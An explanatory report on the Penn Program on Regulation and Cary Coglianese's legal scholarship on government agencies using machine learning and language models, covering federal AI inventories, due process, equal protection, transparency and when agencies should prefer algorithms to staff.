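# The Penn Program on Regulation and Cary Coglianese's Work on AI Regulation

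## The Penn Program on Regulation and the setting of its AI research

The Penn Program on Regulation is a research, teaching and outreach program at the University of Pennsylvania's Carey Law School. It began in 2006 and has more than 60 affiliated faculty members and researchers from eight of the university's schools. They study the rules that governments write for businesses and individuals, and the agencies that write and enforce those rules. Their work came to include AI for two reasons. Government agencies began to use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions or generate output, without a person writing each rule. Private firms were also selling products built on the same techniques, and governments had to decide how to regulate those products.

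The program's teaching ranges from law school courses on regulatory policy to short courses for serving officials and managers. Its researchers study how governments design, enforce and evaluate rules, and recommend improvements. The program also holds public events and workshops on campus, and its affiliates regularly testify at government hearings and sit on advisory committees. Much of this work has nothing to do with AI. Headlines in The Regulatory Review, the program's daily publication, report a $1.2 million award from the energy regulator of Alberta, Canada, for a study of what makes a regulator excellent, and a smaller federal grant to study technical codes and standards.

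Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and of political science, directs the program. Before Penn he taught at Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government. He specializes in empirically testing how well recommended regulatory strategies work, such as negotiation between agencies and businesses or voluntary environmental programs. He was also interested in management-based regulation, which requires firms to identify their own risks and plan against them, before he wrote about AI. Penn Carey Law lists him as a founding editor of the journal *Regulation & Governance*. His biography on the *Contributors* page of Race and Regulation, a podcast he hosts, credits him with more than 200 publications. The same biography lists him as a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, and as chair of its Rulemaking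 Committee. He also wrote a report for ACUS on agencies' use of AI to make decisions.

### The Regulatory Review

Coglianese started the publication in 2009 as RegBlog, a page of occasional short posts on the program's website. A law student, Jonathan Mincer, then proposed a student organization to run it, and from April 2011 RegBlog published new material every weekday. Law students still staff it, with Coglianese as a faculty advisor. The name changed in 2017. Coglianese and the editor-in-chief, Kim Kirschenbaum, explained in The Regulatory Review (2017) that "RegBlog" had never conveyed how much care the editors put into choosing and preparing essays.

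Students write some of the articles in *The Regulatory Review*. The outside contributors are often prominent and come from both parties. The Penn Program on Regulation's page about the publication lists Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, along with federal judges and three former heads of the White House office that reviews regulations. In the year before the publication changed its name, the editors published essays by Warren and the Republican senator Mike Lee on regulatory capture, the process by which special interests gain control of their regulator.

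AI was a regular subject in 2026. The index of The Regulatory Review gives a fair idea of the range:

- On March 10 an essay on the European Union's AI regulation argued that it strikes a unique balance between innovation and fundamental rights.
- On March 23 Coglianese warned officials to beware of AI results that express too much confidence, while accepting that AI can support many of their tasks.
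- On May 28 an article asked whether the EU's regulatory sandboxes, which give firms room to experiment with AI under a regulator's eye, will work, and reported critics' doubts.
- On July 11 the editors collected scholars' views on how regulators should respond to AI companions, the chatbots that people use for company.
- On August 6 an essay on clinical AI argued that federal regulators misunderstand the value of transparency rules.

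The Regulatory Review's *About Us* page states that opinions are the sole responsibility of the people who wrote them, so none of these is a position of the program. The Review has published arguments for both tighter and looser rules. On May 20, an article presented a scholar's case for more regulation of the algorithms that determine health care coverage. Six days later, another essay urged regulators to loosen restrictions on data sharing so that AI could improve. Coglianese's own views have to be taken from work published under his name.

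### What agencies do, and where machine learning comes in

An agency is a government body that a legislature sets up to run a program or oversee an industry. Agencies pay benefits, grant licenses, inspect workplaces and write detailed rules under authority the legislature has given them. Administrative law, Coglianese's field, governs how agencies do these things and how courts review their actions.

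Most of the agency decisions in the AI debate are either adjudication or rulemaking. In adjudication, an agency settles an individual case, such as whether an applicant qualifies for disability benefits or whether a company should lose its license. In rulemaking, the agency issues a general standard, such as a limit on a pollutant, that applies to everyone in a category from then on. A US federal agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then issues a final version with its reasons. Both adjudication and rulemaking can involve a lot of paperwork. The Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year, and a single proposed rule can draw thousands of comments.

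To use machine learning in adjudication, a developer could assemble past cases whose outcomes are known. The software searches them for combinations of facts that went with each outcome, then predicts the outcome of a new case, often as a probability. A disability system might take in an applicant's medical records, estimate the probability that the applicant meets the legal test, and approve every claim above a threshold chosen by the agency. People choose the data, the goal and the threshold, but nobody writes out the steps that lead from the records to the result, which is why critics call such systems black boxes. Ordinary government software, such as a program that adds up points on a fixed scoring sheet, follows written rules that an official can trace line by line.

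Agencies can also use predictions before opening a case, to choose which restaurants to inspect or which tax returns to audit. These uses cause less concern than an automated refusal of benefits because a person still carries out the inspection or audit, although being selected is itself a burden.

The most established use of AI in rulemaking is sorting public comments. At a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Coglianese said that contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them out and sort them into categories. Language-processing tools now do the same job quickly and, in his words, "rather effectively." Some agencies have gone further. The Treasury Department, for example, has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents.

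Another speaker on that panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, feared that officials could just as easily instruct a system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He had in mind a 2025 episode in which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of a set of humanities grants fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, and to answer in fewer than 120 characters. The episode shows how little effort such filtering would take, but it concerned grants, and Walter did not say that any agency had filtered comments in this way.

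### The Optimizing Government project

Penn researchers had taken up many of these issues a decade earlier. The Optimizing Government Project held seven workshops on government use of machine learning between September 2016 and April 2017. The Penn Program on Regulation's *Optimizing Government* page says that Coglianese initiated and led the project with other Penn faculty. According to The Regulatory Review's *Optimizing Government* (2017), he founded it with the criminologist Richard Berk, and Jeremy Sklaroff, a student of law and business, directed it. The Fels Policy Research Initiative, a university body, funded the project. The project's *About Us* page says that the initiative began in 2016 with the aim of making Penn's policy research more visible.

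At the first workshop, on September 22, 2016, speakers explained what machine learning is and why it might be unfair. The next workshop addressed the meaning of fair and equal treatment, on which philosophers and lawyers had as much to say as programmers. In November the group discussed trade-offs. An agency that makes its algorithm fairer may lose some accuracy, and because fairness has several definitions, a system tuned to satisfy one can do worse on another. Officials who choose a definition therefore need to know how it will affect accuracy and how the system will perform under the other definitions.

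The December workshop was the only one in the series about private firms. It covered how regulators should treat "robo-advisors," the programs that recommend retirement plans and other financial products to consumers. In February and March 2017, the speakers returned to government use and asked whether officials could reconcile an inscrutable tool with democratic transparency and accountability, and whether technical methods could make its results easier to understand. The last session covered the practical obstacles officials face when they try to adopt such tools.

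Computer scientists such as Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth spoke in the series, as did the philosopher Samuel Freeman and the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum. The workshops took place years before ChatGPT and mainly concerned software that predicts and ranks. The questions about transparency have become harder since then, because an official can compare a prediction with what later happened but has no such simple check on a summary of ten thousand comments or a draft rule. Coglianese was optimistic about the law, and in May 2017 he and Lehr maintained in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* that government uses of AI fit well within existing legal frameworks.

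### What governments were using

*AI in Adjudication and Administration* (Coglianese and Ben-Dor, 2021) canvasses the digital tools already in use in American courts and administrative agencies at the federal, state and local levels, and separates machine learning from simpler software. Because it collects only known uses, it cannot be used to estimate what share of all decisions involved an algorithm, but it does provide a benchmark for measuring later growth, as Coglianese and Ben-Dor intended.

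Coglianese and Ben-Dor found no fully automated decision-making in either courts or agencies. The courts had not deployed machine learning at all, but they had digitized records, online systems for resolving disputes, and risk-assessment scores, all of which such tools could later build on. Judges consulted the scores on bail, sentencing and parole, but the scores did not learn from data. Agencies were already using machine learning to help deliver services, manage programs and decide where to direct enforcement. Coglianese and Ben-Dor thought the tools were promising, provided that governments managed them responsibly.

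An earlier case in Arkansas shows why that condition matters. In 2016, the state hired a software company to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*, the algorithm cut one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems."

The finding about courts is now out of date, at least for the federal judiciary. *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (LawSites, 2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers surveyed 502 randomly selected federal judges in late 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work, and fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. With so few replies, the true share could be quite different. The judicial use reported in the survey also differs from a court installing a system to recommend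 outcomes, since a judge may only be consulting a chatbot.

In February 2020, researchers at Stanford and New York University gave ACUS a list of 157 AI uses across 64 federal agencies. That December, an executive order required agencies to publish their own inventories. Coglianese and Fu (2023), in *Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, set out to build a fuller catalog. They began with the 410 uses in the inventories on the government's central AI website. A web search for inventories missing from that site added 182, nearly all from the Department of Energy and NASA. They then looked for uses that appeared in no inventory and found 122 on agencies' websites and 39 in law journals.

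Coglianese and Fu's total in August 2023 was 753 uses, at 87 of the 239 agencies they examined. About a fifth came from outside the official inventories, which suggests that the inventories were far from complete at the time. The catalog omits defense and national security agencies because the executive order exempts them. Part of the rise from 157 was due to greater disclosure, since the 2020 researchers had no inventories to draw on. Coglianese and Fu later put the number of nonmilitary uses in 2023 at over 1,300.

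Other counts for the same year differ widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found about 1,200 uses, including planned ones, at 20 agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). TechTarget reports inventory totals of 710 for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the inventories, published the 2025 edition in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase, which matches the higher 2024 figure of 2,133.

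Even the lower rate overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the increase came mostly from listing research projects the agency used to leave out. About 9% of the listed uses had already ended. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting, roughly half the list. The list again omits defense and intelligence uses, and Brookings notes that it also omits any AI use by DOGE.

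The total is also a poor measure of how much any one tool matters. An entry may be a laboratory experiment or a system that thousands of people use every day. Generative AI makes the total even less informative. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. An OMB official said, in remarks reported by FedScoop, that by 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Employees can use a single chatbot for adjudication, rulemaking and office correspondence.

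The inventory's "high-impact" label helps identify algorithms that make decisions, because agencies must apply it where AI output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings counted 445 such uses, 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the information that OMB requires about how the agency controls the risks. Whether the label applies is also open to dispute. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who spoke at the Penn workshops and later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision when a human official also takes part. Friedler thought it much easier to tell whether the system plays any part at all.

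## Whether the law lets agencies decide by algorithm

The May 2017 essay summarized a much longer law review article, *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017), which examined four areas of American law that might stop agencies from using machine learning: limits on delegation, due process, equal protection and transparency. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that agencies could comply with all four if they used the technology responsibly, even for ambitious uses such as software that settles a case with no official reviewing the result or software that picks which rule an agency issues. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai likewise say that the legality of automation depends on responsible decisions about when and how to deploy it. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because each legal argument depends on specific assumptions about how the agency builds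 and checks its system.

### Nondelegation

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency write rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts apply this test loosely and have upheld statutes that simply tell an agency to act in the public interest. They are stricter when Congress gives power to private parties, which the Supreme Court in 1936 called delegation "in its most obnoxious form." Giving power to a machine might seem even more objectionable.

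Coglianese and Lehr answer that a learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize, such as the number of wrong predictions. They argue that if courts find "the public interest" clear enough, they must also find a goal clear enough when it is precise enough to compute. An algorithm also lacks the self-interest that makes private delegations objectionable, and officials can reject its output or shut it off. They compare an algorithm to a measuring instrument. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a federal appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private firm's measurements of radio markets because the commission still decided whether a station merger served the public.

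Coglianese and Lehr's example of automated rulemaking leaves people with a lot to do. Staff at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration would draft several possible workplace safety rules and build a simulation in which employers respond to each one by maximizing profit. The program would then select the rule that best met a goal the agency had set. Coglianese and Lehr accept that regulators will often know too little about an industry to simulate it realistically.

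The argument has a gap, because Congress must supply the intelligible principle, while agency staff or a contractor will usually write the objective function. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot fix a statute that lacks a principle by supplying one itself. Coglianese and Lehr assume that a Congress that authorized algorithms would also state clear goals, but they think an agency is more likely to adopt an algorithm under an existing statute. In that case, the precision of the code does not help, and the agency still relies on the same broad statute, which will usually be enough.

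A statute may also give a decision to "the Secretary," and a challenger could argue that this wording rules out software. Coglianese and Lehr thought courts would probably defer to the agency's reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, but warned that the doctrine might change. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so an agency would now have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

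### Due process and an invented case

Procedural due process requires fair procedure before the government takes away a person's liberty, property or benefits. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much procedure is enough by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including cost.

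In a hypothetical case, Dana, a former warehouse worker with a spinal injury, receives $1,500 a month in disability benefits. At a periodic review, the agency's software uses Dana's medical records to estimate a 41% chance that Dana still meets the legal test. The agency has set the threshold at 50%, so the software ends the payments. Dana can have a hearing before a judge afterward, but argues that the Constitution requires a hearing before the payments stop.

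The **private interest** is the same whether a person or a program makes the decision, because Dana loses the same income either way, but it varies with the type of benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold an in-person hearing before cutting off welfare, and Coglianese and Lehr concede that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning in such cases. The Court required less in *Mathews*, partly because disability benefits do not depend on financial need.

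**The risk of error.** If the agency's tests on old cases showed that 4% of the software's terminations were wrong, Coglianese and Lehr would expect a court to accept that rate. *Mathews* involved a rate of 3.3%, and a later court accepted 4.4%, while courts have rejected rates of 50% or more. The cases in between are inconsistent. One court called 18.96% a slight risk, and another opinion treated 11.67% as a high one.

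These rates mostly count reversals on appeal, which makes them hard to compare with a test result. Suppose the software stops payments to 2,000 people, 120 appeal, and 70 win. The reversal rate is 58% of appeals but only 3.5% of all terminations, and neither figure includes people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. The two sides in *Mathews* had a similar dispute, with figures ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an agency delay each termination long enough for people to request a hearing, and use the results to learn how its test errors relate to reversals. They also note that an agency can adjust which kind of mistake its software makes more often, so a system with a low overall error rate could still err more often against claimants than in their favor.

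The government's interest favors the agency, because hearings before all 2,000 terminations would take money and staff time, and the agency would keep paying benefits while people waited.

Dana would probably lose on these numbers. The later hearing might not help much either, and Coglianese and Lehr treat this as perhaps the more serious due process problem. If a clinic entered one diagnosis incorrectly, Dana would have no easy way to find out whether that entry mattered, and few lawyers or hearing officers could question the model. Coglianese and Lehr would therefore do most of the checking earlier, through a rulemaking on the system's design with peer review or an expert committee. That could catch a badly designed model but would do little about one wrong entry in Dana's file.

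Bell (2021) explains in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that the last step of a Social Security disability decision uses a grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. The grid is crude, but it has the advantage that Dana could find the relevant row and dispute it. Bell argues that administrative law expects agencies to judge people individually by announced criteria. An algorithm can show that people with certain attributes generally warrant some treatment, but not that a particular person deserves it.

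### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from discriminating on grounds such as race. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a challenger must show that the government meant to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough. If a policy openly classifies people by race, however, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few policies pass.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm could use race as a variable without classifying people in this sense. The Supreme Court had objected to policies in which race always counted the same way, such as a university admissions system that gave 20 points to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. In a machine-learning model, the effect of race depends on how it combines with age, income and the other variables, so it could raise one person's score and lower another's within the same group. Including race could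 even help a minority, because an algorithm without information about group membership will mostly fit its predictions to the majority and make more mistakes about everyone else.

This is the article's weakest argument. It assumes that courts will tolerate the use of race unless it consistently helps or hurts a group. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never clearly defined a suspect classification and that some judges might object to any consideration of race. That objection is more likely to succeed since 2023, when the Court struck down admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that weighed race alongside many other factors.

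Under this argument, an agency can also use the model's opacity as a defense. Coglianese and Lehr say that challengers will struggle to prove discriminatory intent because nobody can predict what a variable will do inside the model. But an agency can train the model with and without race and compare the results, and they accept in a footnote that, with enough clean data, the variable might explain a large difference. An agency that never ran this comparison could hardly call its use of the model responsible. It is less clear how the agency should act on the results, since changing outcomes by race after the fact may itself be unlawful discrimination.

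### Fishbowl and reasoned transparency

Courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary and capricious. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* test, a decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also requires agencies to release many of their records on request.

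In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish two kinds of transparency behind these duties. Fishbowl transparency means letting the public see what government does and what information it holds. Reasoned transparency means government explaining why it acted. Giving Dana the agency's source code would be fishbowl transparency, but Dana might still not know why the payments stopped. A letter explaining the grounds for stopping them would be reasoned transparency, even if the code stayed secret.

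Coglianese and Lehr maintain that neither kind requires anything close to total openness. An agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds that the agency should show that the algorithm's results are at least as good as those of the current process. He compares the algorithm to a thermometer. An agency that fines a food company for storing fish too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but nobody expects it to explain how thermometers work. To check an algorithm, an agency could run it on randomly selected cases that officials also decide in the normal way, and have experts review the disagreements. Coglianese expects judges to accept this kind of proof because the Supreme Court has told them to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes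 predictions at the frontiers of science.

The comparison works only when the answer can be checked independently, as a thermometer can be tested in ice water. A disability algorithm would have to learn from past human decisions, and Coglianese cites a Social Security office where some judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Software that matched the judges' average would be more consistent than they were, but the average could still be wrong. The deference cases also concern technical judgments about general risks, so they offer less guidance on what an agency owes a person who asks why it rejected their claim.

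#### Trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

Agencies often buy their software, and FOIA lets them withhold a contractor's trade secrets. Coglianese and Lehr think a contractor could lawfully keep its optimization method secret as long as the agency disclosed the objective. The public would then know why the agency acted but not fully how the software reached its result. They advise agencies to release more than the law requires, including earlier versions of the algorithm and charts showing how much each variable contributes to its predictions.

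The best-known court case is *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016). Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker would not reveal how it weighed its inputs. The court allowed the judge to consider the score but not to let it determine the sentence, and required written warnings about the score's limits. The ruling fits Coglianese and Lehr's view that due process can tolerate secret code. It is weaker support for full automation, since a judge still made the decision. COMPAS also may not have used machine learning, as Coglianese and Lehr describe it as apparently a more traditional tool built on theories about how people behave.

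Agencies also have reason to keep algorithms secret because people may game a rule once they know it. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert proposes giving regulators, auditors and approved researchers detailed access while telling the people affected much less. He would limit this to cases where people have strong incentives to game the system, they have the skill to do it, and the score differs from what it is supposed to measure. Credit scores meet all three conditions. Talbert admits that secrecy makes decisions harder to challenge, and says people should still be told that an algorithm was involved, what general kinds of information it used and how to seek redress.

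This would make a benefits agency both the regulator and the user of the algorithm, so the auditors would have to be independent. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of secrecy because decision-makers can cite gaming and trade secrets to protect themselves. They would make disclosure depend on how accurate the algorithm is and who bears its mistakes. Where errors fall much more heavily on some social groups, they would presume that more disclosure is due and let the decision-maker argue otherwise. That gives Dana a better chance of getting information than a general rule in favor of secrecy would.

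### Expertise, accountability and empathy

In 2021 Coglianese argued that automation was not only legal but could serve the purposes of administrative law better than the current system, by making agencies more expert and keeping them accountable to elected officials. His evidence on expertise was that algorithms can be more accurate than people. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, chose an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide because it did better than experienced psychiatrists. On accountability, he argued that thousands of officials may drift from what Congress wanted or serve private interests, whereas software follows the goal it was given. Because programmers need an exact goal, automation might also lead Congress to write clearer statutes.

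Coglianese worries most about empathy. The *Mathews* test gives weight to accuracy and cost, but almost none to whether anyone listened, so an agency could pass it and still leave people like Dana with nobody to talk to. Some judges might respond by recognizing a right to a human decision. Coglianese opposes that because the public would have to accept human error and bias along with the human contact. He prefers a "right to human empathy," under which courts would ask whether some interests are important enough to require an agency to offer personal help alongside the automated process. Automation could free up staff for this work. He quotes a report that federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

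Coglianese does not settle whether the official who listens to Dana could restart the payments. An official without that power could offer Dana sympathy but could not change the result. Giving the official that power would bring back some of the discretion that Coglianese wants automation to reduce.

#### Citron and Calo's objections

The legal scholar Danielle Citron had raised different concerns in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automation bypasses both public comment in rulemaking and the notice and hearing that due process requires in individual cases. Programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code, without public comment, and the system then applies the altered policy to people who never learn why the decision went against them. In Colorado, programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron also doubted that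 human review would fix these problems, because officials tend to trust computers. She called for audit trails, public testing of software, and hearing officers who explain how much they relied on the system.

Citron and Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, made a broader argument in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to respond to problems with expertise and flexibility. In Calo and Citron's view, agencies that automate give up both, along with the justification for their power. Calo and Citron cite lawsuits over benefits and other rights that exposed bizarre results nobody could explain. They say agencies should adopt tools only when the tools strengthen the case for having agencies, but they do not want to ban the technology.

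Coglianese and Lehr cite Citron's concern about opacity and answer that the law requires only the general explanation described above. A public rulemaking on the algorithm would also address part of Citron's objection. Coglianese would answer the objection about expertise by saying that an agency becomes more expert when its decisions become more accurate, and that people still design, test and audit the system.

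The reply is convincing for a system that an agency has properly tested and continues to check. But it leaves open how the agency keeps enough expertise to do the checking after software has replaced the staff who knew the work. When nobody catches a system's mistakes, the result can be a failure like Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Bell adds that agency leaders may find data specialists even harder to manage than the officials they replaced. Courts may not provide the missing oversight. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which greater sophistication makes agencies harder for judges and Congress to understand. Courts have historically responded by reviewing procedure instead of substance, and an agency can follow proper procedure and still use a bad model.

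### Language models

In their 2017 article, Coglianese and Lehr assumed that officials would tell the algorithm what to optimize. When an agency uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, the official only writes a request. The official may have a clear goal, but the answer isn't guided by an objective function written for that decision. A private company has trained the model to predict likely text and adjusted how it responds, making many of the choices that the article left to government.

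In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review in March 2026, Coglianese describes ChatGPT recommending that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its ozone limit from 70 parts per billion to 60, and giving plausible reasons. The agency could not lawfully issue a rule on that basis alone. Officials can check a narrow tool that makes the same kind of decision many times by counting how often it is right. They can't check ChatGPT's recommendation this way because the agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so they would still have to compare the likely effects of different limits themselves. Coglianese does support using tools that officials can validate, and argues that an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use one proven better than its staff.

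As an example of what can go wrong, he also cites DOGE staff's use of a language model to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that did not directly support patient care. The model reportedly flagged contracts for critical safety equipment, and the employee who wrote the code later said that nobody should simply act on its results. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, DOGE also proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, though the expected wave of proposals had not appeared when the post was published.

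Arvind Salem, a research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, thinks there is a more basic legal problem. His June 2026 essay, which recounts the Arkansas home-care case, starts from the *State Farm* rule that agencies may not rely on improper factors. An agency cannot tell which factors affected a language model's output, and the model's explanation may not give the real reason. Vendors often keep their training data confidential, and that data can include racist posts from social media. Human officials can also hide their real reasons, and courts respond by scrutinizing the procedures those officials follow. Salem doubts that courts should extend this approach to AI, because agencies can choose not to use AI and because the oaths of office and whistleblower protections that encourage honesty in officials have no effect on a model.

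Salem is right about the explanations, and this undercuts an apparent advantage of language models over older algorithms, their ability to write out their reasons. His point about training data goes too far, because a model that has processed racist posts does not necessarily use race to decide a disability claim, any more than an official who has read them does. An agency could test whether a model does by changing only the claimant's race in each file and seeing whether the answers change.

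So Coglianese's standard would still allow a language model to help decide cases like Dana's. The agency could run the model on thousands of old files and compare its answers with the final outcomes, as it would with any other algorithm. The agency would have to check the written reasons separately, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

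## When an agency should prefer an algorithm to human judgment

Even if the law lets an agency automate a review like Dana's, the agency still has to decide whether software would do the job better than its staff. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai 2022) treats this as a choice between two imperfect systems. An algorithm is a series of steps that leads to a result, so the procedure that officials follow when they review a claim is also an algorithm. Coglianese and Lai call such procedures "human algorithms" and compare them with the digital algorithms that might replace them. They argue that human decisions have the same faults that critics find in machine learning (complexity, inscrutability and a tendency to bias), sometimes to a worse degree. They conclude that an agency should compare the software with how its staff actually perform.

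The argument requires only that officials make mistakes and that an agency can measure how many. It does not depend on whether the brain runs algorithms.

### How often people and algorithms get it wrong

*A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (2020), which Coglianese wrote for ACUS with contributions from Lai, surveys research on human error. People can keep only about four variables in mind at once. One study found that surgeons in training were fatigued for 48% of their waking hours, which raised the risk of medical error by 22%. In another, Danish politicians had to pick the better-performing of two schools. They chose correctly when the labels were "School A" and "School B," but did much worse when the labels revealed which school was private.

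The evidence closest to Dana's case is the study of the Dallas Social Security office, where three judges approved no more than 30% of claims and three others approved more than 70%. The Social Security Administration disputed parts of the study. If the judges had similar mixes of cases, many results depended on who heard the claim, though the figures cannot show which judges were right.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Coglianese cites a study of parole rulings in which the share of requests judges granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to 65% after a food break. He attributes the pattern to fatigue. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard later pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Coglianese and Lai also discuss the Challenger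 explosion and the Bay of Pigs invasion, without insisting that AI would have prevented either. Both involved one-off decisions, which are poor candidates for machine learning.

Evidence that people make mistakes does not prove that software makes fewer. For a comparison, Coglianese and Lai cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm making bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The estimate comes from past cases and is hard to check because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Evidence from routine use comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose software assigns 81% of the codes that classify workplace injuries and is more accurate, on average, than a trained human coder.

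Coglianese also warns that many studies in which AI beat doctors at reading medical images used weak methods or never tested the software in real conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), describes a modest advantage, with formulas right 73% of the time in the median study and clinicians 68%. A gap of that size would mean 125,000 fewer mistakes a year across 2.5 million disability claims, but an agency would have to show that its own decisions would improve by as much.

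### Fewer mistakes, but more for one group

An agency can't always tell from the total number of mistakes who bears them. In an invented example, an agency reviews 10,000 disability cases a year. Large hospitals supply complete digital records for 8,000 of them, and small clinics supply incomplete records for the other 2,000.

| Who decides | Hospital cases (8,000) | Clinic cases (2,000) | All cases (10,000) |
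|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 800 wrong (10%) | 200 wrong (10%) | 1,000 wrong (10%) |
| Algorithm | 400 wrong (5%) | 400 wrong (20%) | 800 wrong (8%) |

The algorithm makes 200 fewer mistakes but doubles the error rate for clinic patients. The agency would do better to use the algorithm for hospital cases and leave clinic cases to officials, which would produce 600 mistakes. It could find this option only by measuring each group separately.

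The problem is harder if the two groups differ by race, because assigning people to different decision-makers by race would probably be unlawful. The agency could try to collect better data on the smaller group. Otherwise it would have to choose between more mistakes overall and more mistakes about people in that group.

Coglianese considers a similar case in the ACUS report, in which an algorithm is more accurate and efficient but makes more harmful mistakes about a historically disadvantaged racial group. He doubts that officials can meaningfully measure the gains and losses in the same units. He wants them to weigh both, but does not say how much extra accuracy would justify the harm.

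Coglianese argues that bias is easier to correct in software than in people, since retraining one algorithm is easier than retraining two million federal employees. When researchers found racial bias in an algorithm that allocated health care, they quickly built a prototype that corrected it. But someone has to look for the bias, and until someone does, the program repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it.

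### The ACUS framework

Under Coglianese's framework, an agency first determines whether a task suits machine learning. It must be able to state its goal mathematically, which can be difficult even when the goal seems obvious. For example, regulators once set standards for child-resistant packaging that kept children out but also made the packages hard for adults to open. Many adults left them open, and the regulators had to redefine the goal.

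The agency also needs data on a large number of similar cases. X-rays of miners who claim black lung benefits would probably qualify. Asylum claims are much harder, because each depends on whether one person has a "well-founded fear of future persecution." The data must also resemble the cases the algorithm will process. A model trained on data from ordinary economic conditions may fail in a recession caused by a pandemic.

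Coglianese wrote these conditions for narrow tools that learn a single task from the agency's data. A large language model can produce a plausible answer to an asylum claim without that data, so a lack of data no longer prevents an agency from automating. But the agency still needs past cases with reliable outcomes to test the model.

Once a task meets the conditions, officials compare the algorithm with the current process. Coglianese considers three ways to do this:

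- **The *Mathews* test** would usually come down to accuracy alone, because its other two factors rarely count against software.
- **A full cost-benefit analysis** would cover every effect, but officials would have to put a dollar value on each one, which is often impractical.
- **A multi-factor analysis**, which Coglianese prefers, is a checklist. Officials rate both options on each criterion, for example with a plus, a minus or a mixed mark, and then decide which criteria matter most.

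The criteria cover the agency's own goals, such as accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, and the effects on the people it serves and the wider public. A chatbot with obvious flaws might still be better than hours on hold. The Postal Service could reasonably accept a few more missorted letters for a large saving, but an agency that licenses commercial pilots has to consider their passengers too.

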